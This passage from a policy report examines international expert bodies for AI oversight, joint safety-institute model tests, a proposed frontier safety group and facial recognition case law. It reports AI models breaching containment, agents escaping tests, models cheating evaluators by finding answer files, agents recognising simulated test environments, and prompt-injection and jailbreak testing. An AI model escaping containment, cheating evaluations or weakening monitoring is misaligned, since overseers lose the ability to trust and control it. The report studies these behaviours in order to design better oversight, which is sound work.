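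Member states gave their approval in exchange for the national quotas. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have someone ready for this work. He wanted the Commission to use the exception for missing expertise and to choose people who had tested advanced models, including younger researchers. He credited much of the code's success to its vice-chairs' hands-on knowledge and long hours of work.

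The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists at least one member from every EU country, and 49 of the 60 members come from the EU, Iceland or Norway. The other 11 include two Americans, two Canadians, two Britons and a Chinese researcher. Some members fit Zenner's description well, such as Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who co-founded organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Reserving one seat per EU country takes up 27 of the panel's 60 places. Doing the same for UN members would take 193, so a global group would have to share seats by region.

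Four of the code's 13 authors also joined the panel: Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. They can explain what a vague clause was meant to achieve, and a standing group should preserve that kind of knowledge. They may also be slow to admit that one of their own clauses does not work, but the risk seems small because they have 56 colleagues from elsewhere.

#### How a qualified alert works

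The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. Members can start preparing one without a request, but they need reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk across the EU or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, one of which is a compute threshold.

At least half the members plus one (31 of the 60) must vote for the alert. It goes to the AI Office over a secure channel with the reasons and the relevant facts. The Office then has two weeks from when the alert is complete to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when that information arrives. The Office can demand documents from the developer, have the model evaluated, or ask for corrective measures. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties such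 as reporting serious incidents.

The Office can also close the alert without acting. The regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert. Alerts are also not on the list of documents that the panel's secretariat must publish, so the public might never learn that 31 experts had voted to warn about a model.

Access to evidence could be an even greater obstacle. To see a developer's confidential documents, the member in charge of a task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and the AI Office must then agree that the request is necessary and proportionate. Only that member and two contributors may read the documents. If they found something alarming and proposed an alert, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed would have to come from people who had not seen the documents. This protects trade secrets,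 but it is difficult for scientists, who are used to judging evidence for themselves. A frontier safety group that held confidential test results would need a better arrangement, perhaps one that let more members read them after getting security clearance.

#### The first six months

Early on, the AI Act scientific panel had to deal with the loss-of-control incidents at AI companies that became public in 2026, including the one at OpenAI that the UN panel described in its September brief. It held a special meeting about them on 9 October with Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI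 Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Within about six weeks of the special meeting, two of the leading developers had received legally backed requests that included questions from independent scientists. None of the international expert groups on AI, including the UN panel, can put questions to developers in this way.

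On 23 November the members met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert, and the panel had little need for one in this case because the AI Office was already acting. Alerts would matter more if the Office overlooked a danger or hesitated for political reasons to confront an American company.

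Uuk reports that three organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders in November. The organisations pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example on compute use and test results.

### What the two processes have in common and where they differ

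| | Framework Convention | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the drafts | The chair and secretariat, then states in a closed group | 13 independent experts |
| Time to write the text | About two years | Just over nine months |
| Access for outsiders | Observers, kept out of the drafting group from January 2023 | About 1,000 participants, with extra workshops for developers |
| Who had to agree | Negotiating states, then each state that ratifies | The Commission and member states, then each company that signs |
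| Legal force | Binding on its parties once in force | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law |

The difference in speed shrinks when the political negotiations before the code are counted. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and more than three years of bargaining followed before the code's opening session. The EU took a little over four years to get from that proposal to a finished code, while the Council of Europe took about five from the start of the CAHAI to the adopted treaty. The code's experts worked quickly because politicians had already decided who would have duties and who could enforce them. At the Council of Europe, states were still arguing in the last months about whether the treaty would cover companies at all, a political question that experts could not settle for them.

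Independent experts had far more influence over the text of the EU code than over that of the Council of Europe treaty. They chose the code's wording, and everyone else had to react to it, whereas the CAHAI's specialists mostly influenced what the treaty's negotiators discussed. The difference also reflects the subject matter, because governments are more willing to let scientists write a procedure for testing models than a rule on what police or intelligence services may do. A frontier safety group could hope for a role like that of the experts who drafted the code, but a surveillance and rights group should probably expect one closer to the CAHAI's.

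The labels "binding" for the treaty and "voluntary" for the code are also misleading. In late 2026 the treaty did not yet bind even the one party that had ratified it, while most of the leading Western developers were already using the code to show that they complied with a law backed by fines. Treaty drafters could copy the EU arrangement by putting a short duty in the main text, such as an obligation to test models for dangerous capabilities, and leaving the method to a code that experts revise. This would work only if some authority could enforce the duty, as the Commission does in the EU. The Framework Convention leaves enforcement to each state.

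Both drafting teams disbanded when their work was done. The code's drafters had to settle evaluation methods a few weeks at a time, while companies and campaigners argued over them, because no standing group had methods ready. The next version can start from a better position because the scientific panel's tasks include developing evaluation methods, tools and templates. Those tasks do not include writing the code, so the Commission will again have to decide who drafts it.

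## A frontier safety group: what joint model tests show

The Network has done more than any other existing international body to develop shared evaluation methods, by having several governments' institutes test the same models and compare results. It published three of these joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a later one and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

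| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| Languages and cybersecurity, early 2025 | Singapore for all ten languages; Australia and Japan repeated one each | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm; separate cyber tests |
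| AI agents, mid-2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea, on fraud and data leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia on hacking | Unnamed, some open and some closed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking challenges |

### One model, three scores

In the pilot, three institutes gave the same school mathematics problems to the same model. Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, while Britain had 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they found that their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

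The reading test produced a wider gap between the teams' scores, though this time no team had made a mistake. The American team told the model to reason step by step, refined its instructions and got a score of 82.7 out of 100. The British team gave basic instructions and got 73.3. The Singaporean team, which also showed the model four examples, got 77.5. The American score is closer to what the model can do when testers try hard to get good results, and the British score is closer to what it does without that effort. A treaty that based a duty on a score without specifying how hard testers must try would give developers an incentive to test their models badly.

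### Harm in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another AI model judged each answer, then people who knew the language checked it, and their verdict took precedence over the model's.

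*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. Other languages mostly scored slightly below English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored 8 to 14 points below the best other language.

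The AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Typically, the model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge had counted the answer as safe because of the warning. A rule that let developers rely on automated scoring without human checks would therefore miss a common kind of failure.

Canada's reviewers found that one prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, a copyright that expired in Canada in 2016. Lawyers should have caught the error. An international test of illegal behaviour has to specify which country's law applies.

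The same exercise included more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 longer hacking tasks for Mistral Large, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

### Agents are harder to score

Nine members tested AI agents in the third exercise, which did not include the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave the agents simulated tools, such as email and banking, and three kinds of task: openly malicious requests, harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, and harmless requests that were easy to carry out unsafely.

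*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These low pass rates reflect more than unsafe behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed in execution. Canada's team found that agents working in Farsi sometimes did less harm only because they could not finish the task, and it expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A drafter would need separate figures for harm, refusal and incompetence.

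The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, so nobody could tell whether such an agent met a legal standard of 50 per cent. The two AI judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some agents identified the environment as simulated, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside it.

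Language gaps have persisted in newer agents. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in ten languages besides English and found that performance dropped by 8.8 to 18.4 points. Larger models did not close the gap. The study measured ability rather than safety, but Canada's experience with Farsi suggests that the two are hard to separate.

Britain led the hacking tests, which used software from the American institute even though the United States did not take part. Two open models attempted each challenge ten times while the testers varied one setting at a time. Removing a tool, rewording the instructions or doubling the amount of text a model could process in an attempt made little difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results. The report's body and closing summary name different models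 here, so a drafter who relied only on the summary would risk copying an error.

Faults in the test itself mattered more. Testers found signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. In one challenge, a wrong file name in the instructions caused four of ten attempts to fail. Errors like these make a model look less dangerous than it is, so a reporting rule should require someone to read the records of failed attempts.

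### Who gets to run a test

Seventy people contributed to the third exercise, but their roles differed greatly. Adan and colleagues (2026) examined what all ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is also no record of Canada, a much richer country, running one. Money alone therefore doesn't explain the division of work, and some members may have preferred it.

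Kenya reviewed the results in Kiswahili, but the records don't show whether it could have repeated the tests independently. The study recommends that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Members without enough staff could borrow researchers, as Australia did from a national science agency, a university and three smaller organisations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

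### What the Network agreed and left open

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 to turn their experience into common principles. They agreed on eight, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before running it;
- explain their methods so that others can repeat it;
- choose settings that suit its purpose, whether best-case or everyday performance;
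- check the results for faults;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and test under realistic conditions;
- consider other languages and cultures.

These principles are sensible but commit no one to much. The disagreements are more useful to a treaty drafter because they show where there is still no agreed text. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members had written papers on the open questions by the Network's next meeting on evaluation practice, in Seoul in July 2026.

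| Left open in San Diego | Paper by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Must a test rest on a theory of how a capability leads to harm? | None listed |
| What should evaluators with few resources test first? | France: whatever could change a decision, starting with quick tests |
| What should they publish? | Canada: aims and methods, but not hazardous data or ways around safeguards |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
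| How should they test whole systems rather than models? | Singapore: in realistic settings, scoring the steps as well as the outcome |

In Seoul the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also presented its first guidance document, *Best Practice*. Under this guidance, evaluators should record the model version, the company serving the model, the code and every relevant setting, and keep full logs. They should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, typically the remaining 20 to 30 per cent. They should also compare automated scores with human judgement on a sample. Much of this could go into a technical annex unchanged, and the document already refers to the EU code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible.

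But the guidance covers only automated tests of models. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Those are most of the subjects a frontier safety treaty would address. The Network plans to work on agents next. If the guidance takes until late 2027, that work would start three years after the pilot.

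#### A narrower name

The Network dropped "safety" from its name at the San Diego meeting. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that the American government had already dropped the word from the name of its own institute and later dropped it from that of a related consortium. The new name describes what members were already doing, since the exercises were about methods and did not determine whether a model was safe. It also signals that drafters should expect help with measurement rather than verdicts on safety.

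Britain became coordinator at the same time. This was less of a change than it seemed, because the head of Britain's institute had already been elected chair in July 2025, replacing an American, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the coordinator's role in shaping common work and mentions no authority over members.

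The United States still hosted the meeting and sees the Network as a way to promote its own approach. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and lists countering authoritarian influence among the aims of American participation, so the United States would probably oppose full membership for China.

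### Access before release

The joint exercises relied largely on models that anyone could download. A frontier safety group would need access to models before release, when a warning is most useful. Only a few governments can arrange this. The British and American institutes each have an agreement to test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft also plans to share testing methods through the Network, but this doesn't give the other eight members unreleased models to test.

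Giving the US government access to models is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government their leading models up to 30 days before release, and in August the White House finalised tests of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the voluntary arrangement works as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

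A developer could decline to cooperate with an international group, or a government could block a model for 19 days in the middle of a test. The group therefore needs a written agreement with each host government on whether foreign members keep their test access during such a block. The United States might refuse to guarantee that access, in which case the group should plan to rely on American institutes for some tests and say so in its reports.

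#### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have recently given some private evaluators more access than most governments have. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to its employees' and compared these evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

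These terms are better than those METR had a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text, so readers could not tell whether the company had changed anything important.

METR had already found a partial remedy. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge a report without seeing the redacted material.

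In September more than 100 people signed an open letter setting stricter conditions, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It would rule out evaluators that a developer owns, that do other significant business with the developer, or whose payment depends on their findings. It also asks developers to admit several organisations and let them disclose their disagreements. An international group could adopt these conditions almost unchanged, but evaluators would still need a legal right of access because developers can end voluntary access. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing the same month, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on a standards body of their own, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google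 are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If governments are slow, that body's methods may become the default.

### A workable constitution

A group of about 24 independent experts could cover the subject and still be small enough to agree on wording. It could not run large tests itself, since one exercise took 70 people. Institutes and private evaluators would run them, while the group would design the tests, compare the results and write text for drafters.

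| Expertise | Members | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test design and statistics | 5 | Small differences in method changed scores by several points |
| Agents, oversight and loss of control | 4 | The Network's guidance does not cover them |
| Cybersecurity and containment | 4 | Agents have already escaped from tests |
| Biological and chemical security | 3 | Few AI specialists can judge these dangers |
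| Languages and local use | 3 | Automated judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili |
| Incident investigation | 2 | Aviation and medicine have long experience of it |
| Treaty and standards law | 3 | Someone must turn results into duties |

The subjects largely match the priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Its list of contributors also suggests who might work together, since it includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab. However, they agreed on research topics and did not have to exchange secrets.

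Eight of the 24 members should have security clearance, and no more than four of those should be American or British, so that the group doesn't mostly repeat what two governments have told it. The other 16 seats would be open to experts from countries whose citizens cannot get clearance for this work, including China. Confidentiality agreements like METR's could give members access to commercial secrets that are not state secrets.

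Cleared and uncleared members need different tasks. In the EU's scientific panel, most of the people who vote on an alert may not have seen the evidence. The group would avoid this by having only its cleared members decide whether a confidential result supports a developer's claim. They would answer "yes", "no" or "unable to assess" and record any dissent. All 24 members would then decide what developers in general should have to test and report, using only evidence that all of them could read.

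Confidential results would stay with the institute that produced them, and cleared members would read them there. A developer would have 30 days to request redactions of trade secrets or dangerous details, but could not remove a conclusion. Every report would state whether the omitted material mattered, as METR's did, and whether anyone had asked for a delay. If a test revealed an immediate danger, the cleared members would inform the host government at once and publish later.

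#### Text for drafters

Test protocols would probably be the group's most useful product. A protocol would specify the purpose of a test, the number of attempts, the tools and time allowed, the scoring method and the records to keep. Governments would still set the pass mark, and testing would be mandatory for any model covered by a compute threshold or other criterion.

The group's second product would be definitions. The Network describes an AI agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and decides for itself how to complete a task. The UN panel's definition doesn't mention a loop, so a system that makes one plan and carries it out in a single pass might count as an agent under the panel's definition but not the Network's. The group could list such cases before a treaty committee chose its words.

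Developers also need to know which incidents to report. About 400 scientists called in October 2026 for an international body to keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Recent events suggest four categories:

- **Containment failure:** a model reaches a network or system that its operators meant to keep closed to it.
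- **Interference with oversight:** a model cheats an evaluator, hides its actions or weakens its monitoring.
- **Unauthorised outside action:** a model enters or changes a system that belongs to someone else.
- **Serious misuse:** a person uses a model to cause or attempt large-scale harm.

The OpenAI incident that the UN panel examined would fall into the first three, so a report form must allow more than one answer. The form should also cover failed attempts, since a blocked escape can be as informative as a successful one.

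The United States already has a method for preparing such text. NIST has a group of experts in its AI consortium write "zero drafts", preliminary standards made as complete as possible before they enter the formal process. A frontier safety group could send the same draft to a treaty committee and a standards body, so neither would have to write its own first draft.

### From a disputed result to a reporting rule

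Suppose a treaty requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of 100 hacking tasks. An unreleased model solves 60, but in 15 of these it seems to have cheated, for example by finding an answer file that the testers had left on the machine. The developer counts the 15 as failures and reports 45 per cent. One institute counts them as successes and reports 60 per cent. Another excludes them and reports 53 per cent (45 of 85). The model needs the extra safeguards under two of the three methods.

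This example is invented, but METR encountered the problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended heavily on how METR treated suspected cheating.

The institutes would first exchange code, settings and logs, as the pilot teams did, to rule out an ordinary mistake. A third institute would then repeat the test without the answer file. Meanwhile, two cleared reviewers would read the 15 suspicious attempts separately, without knowing which decision would trigger the safeguards. If they agreed on 12 and disagreed on three, the report would give both numbers. The pilot teams resolved their mathematics scores within about two months, so this work could fit between two sessions of a treaty committee.

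The cleared members would publish a finding on this model, and the developer could respond. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. The group should do the same, so that outsiders can see whether new evidence or pressure changed its finding.

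The full group would then write a rule for all developers, without naming the model or revealing the tasks. For each test, a developer would have to report:

- the success rate with suspected cheating counted as success, counted as failure and left out;
- the number of suspected cases and how reviewers identified them;
- the margin of error, the number of attempts and the model version and settings.

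The experts could agree on this much because it only requires disclosure. Governments would still have to choose whether the highest or the lowest of the three rates triggers the safeguards, so the experts would leave that choice in square brackets. Using the highest rate would impose safeguards on some models that merely found a careless tester's notes, while using the lowest would exempt some models that cheated by skilful hacking. The group would explain both effects, and the drafting body would choose the rule and put it in an annex that it could revise.

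The rule would also have to cover developers that refuse to hand over their logs. Reviewers could answer "unable to assess", as with the Montreal Protocol's exemptions. The highest reported rate should then stay in force until the developer produces the evidence.

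## A surveillance and rights group: what court cases and field trials show

A government can threaten to block a developer's model if the developer refuses to hand over its test logs, but in surveillance a government often holds the records itself and may also have a seat on the drafting body. Many of the questions are also legal, and the people who know most about false matches are those whom police have stopped because of one. A group on surveillance and rights would therefore get much of its evidence from courts, regulators and affected people.

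### What judges have decided

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist holding a protest banner. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him in less than two days and arrested him at a station a week after the protest. A court fined him about 283 euros for failing to give notice of a demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object". In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros in damages.

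Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition. Russian law did not require them to record its use, and their report did not explain how they had identified him. The judges inferred that they had used it from the speed of the identification, the government's failure to deny it and public reports of similar cases. If the judges had required direct proof, any state could have avoided review by keeping no records.

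In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the judges said that live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time, needs the highest level of justification. But they expressly left open whether police may use facial recognition in general. Cocito (2024) reads the judgment as ruling out blanket use against protesters unless detailed rules and adequate safeguards exist. On that reading, a state with better rules might win a similar case.

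English courts have concentrated on the quality of the rules. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that police cameras had scanned his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his case that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, because its policies did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required". *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) recounts that the force also had too few safeguards against racial or gender bias to meet its equality duties. Yet the court thought the effect on Bridges was negligible, since he was not on the watchlist and nobody stopped him. It gave that effect no extra weight even though the cameras had scanned many other people.

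According to Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, English judges did not rule on AI in public decisions again for more than five years. The new case began in February 2024, when cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy. High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed the claim in April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

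The London policy allows cameras at hotspots for crime or missing persons, at certain events and infrastructure sites, and where police have intelligence about a particular person. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rise, is in the top quarter for the police district. The claimants' expert calculated that police could place cameras in 85 per cent of London under the hotspot rules, then revised the figure to 62 per cent after the police criticised his method. The judges called both figures "unenlightening". They had to decide whether the rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, and a clear rule can still cover most of a city. They found the same concern with arbitrariness in a European Court ruling of July 2025, *AR v. United Kingdom*.

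The police won, but the judgment leaves some legal questions open. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and their lawyers only "faintly asserted" discrimination, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. The court left room for a discrimination claim with proper evidence, and Thompson said he would appeal. Page (2026) also argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

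Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, holding that the US constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the department's own policy already treated matches only as leads. London's policy contains a similar warning. A warning alone is easy to ignore, so drafters should require officers to write down their other evidence before an arrest.

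### What accuracy trials measure

Live facial recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested this trade-off in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It ran the software, which Essex Police uses, on 2022 street footage of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff nearly 4,000 times in total.

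The laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 faces to provoke more errors, then scaled the results down to watchlists of more realistic sizes. The last column of this table gives figures for a list of 18,000, calculated with the laboratory's method.

| Threshold | Walks by listed people that the software recognised | False alerts in the test | Expected false alerts per 100,000 unlisted passers-by |
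|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 120 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 52 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 17 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 5 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | Too few to estimate |

At low thresholds, false alerts were much more common for some groups than for others. With the full list and a threshold of 40, Black women set off false alerts on 10.2 per cent of their walks and white women on 0.2 per cent. At a threshold of 50, with a list of 18,000, the expected false-alert rate for Black women was still about 1 in 375, well above the limit of 1 in 1,000 that British police guidance suggests for most situations.

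The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. But seven false alerts are too few to rule out a real difference. The same scaling gives a rate of about 1 in 1,200 for Black women at this threshold, just inside the guidance, with a standard error as large as the estimate.

The group averages also imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts, on about half of her walks, and that she still set off two at a threshold of 60. Someone who resembles a person on the list can trigger alerts repeatedly, as Thompson might whenever his brother is on a watchlist. A legal limit on the average error rate would not protect the woman or Thompson. Testers should therefore report how many people set off false alerts as well as the number of false alerts.

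#### From the laboratory to the street

Results on the street can be much worse than in the laboratory. University of Cambridge researchers tested the Essex system at the same threshold of 55 and found it recognised just over half of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The laboratory's figure was 89 per cent. A drafter who used that figure in an impact assessment would greatly overstate the cameras' benefits.

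According to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026), both studies found that the software was best at recognising Black men, but only the Cambridge difference was statistically significant. A news report, *Algorithm bias halts Essex Police facial recognition trial* (2026), says the study had 188 volunteers and that the system was 31 per cent more likely to identify Black people than white people. These were correct matches, not false alerts, but the disparity still means that a wanted Black person is more likely to be caught than a wanted white person on the same street. The force paused its use of the cameras after the study, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

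Essex Police resumed using the cameras in April 2026, and the software company later announced that the cameras had scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 55, that many scans would produce about 62 false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000 and about six with a watchlist of 1,800. Police may have used a stricter threshold or a very short watchlist, but nobody can judge the company's figure without knowing the threshold and the length of the watchlist.

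Thresholds also don't carry over from one product to another, so an international rule that named a single threshold for all systems would be meaningless. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that campaigners noticed Essex Police had promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure that came from tests of the software used in London, which is a different product.

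The error rate also depends on the denominator. From January to early September 2024, the London system produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, or 0.003 per cent, while 2.1 per cent of its alerts were false. Both figures are correct, but the first is about 700 times smaller, so a treaty that capped "the error rate" without defining it would encourage states to report the lower one. London police raised their threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024 and counted 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025.

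The worst published disparities come from a different use of the technology, in which British police search their national database for matches to still images, such as a frame from a shop's camera. DIGIT reports that the software returned false matches for 5.5 per cent of Black subjects, 4.0 per cent of Asian subjects and 0.04 per cent of white subjects, in what the testers called a limited set of circumstances. In its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office says that trained staff check every match and that the government has bought new software that can run without significant differences between groups.

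Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that government tests in 2022, before the laboratory's 2025 study, had already found more false matches for women than for men, and performance that varied by race. Britain's biometrics commissioner responded that meaningful oversight depends on the timely publication of such research. A standing group should therefore ask states to publish accuracy tests by a fixed deadline, including those with embarrassing results.

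### Expert guidance that reached a courtroom

Three standing bodies already write guidance on this subject. The oldest of the treaty bodies is the consultative committee of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. Each party appoints a representative, so most members are closer to government experts than to independent ones. The committee can propose ways to improve the treaty's application and give opinions on it, but its guidelines are not binding.

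Its 2021 guidelines on facial recognition say that the law should set out, for each use, the exact purpose, the minimum accuracy, how long police may keep photographs, and how auditors can check all this. They also call for a democratic debate on live facial recognition in public places and raise the possibility of a moratorium. In Glukhin's case, the European Court of Human Rights quoted the guidelines at length and cited them when it called the technology particularly intrusive. The court relied on them in this binding judgment two years after the committee adopted them, and no state had to ratify them first.

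The European Data Protection Board brings together the heads of the EU's national data protection authorities. Expert subgroups of the authorities' staff prepare its guidelines. The guidelines are not laws, but the authorities that adopt them also enforce data protection law, so police forces and companies have good reason to follow them.

The Board adopted its final guidelines on police use of facial recognition in April 2023, less than a month before the judges in Glukhin's case first met to deliberate. The judges quoted the guidelines too, but did not adopt the Board's strongest position, that remote biometric identification in public has no place in a democratic society. EU lawmakers did not adopt it either when they wrote the AI Act's exceptions for police. Judges and lawmakers seem to have been more willing to use experts' descriptions of the intrusion and the safeguards than their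 calls for a ban.

The Berlin Group, formally the International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology, has met since 1983. Data protection authorities and other specialists in the group write working papers on new technologies, often before legislators take an interest. The papers have no legal force, and their influence depends on whether authorities use them in their own countries.

A new group should build on these bodies, since they have decades of experience handling personal data. But wrongful arrests, the right to protest and the statistics of accuracy trials go beyond data protection, and none of the three bodies gives affected people a vote. The new group could supply the Convention 108 committee with test methods and draft clauses, which the committee could adopt as guidelines.

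### National security and states that refuse to answer

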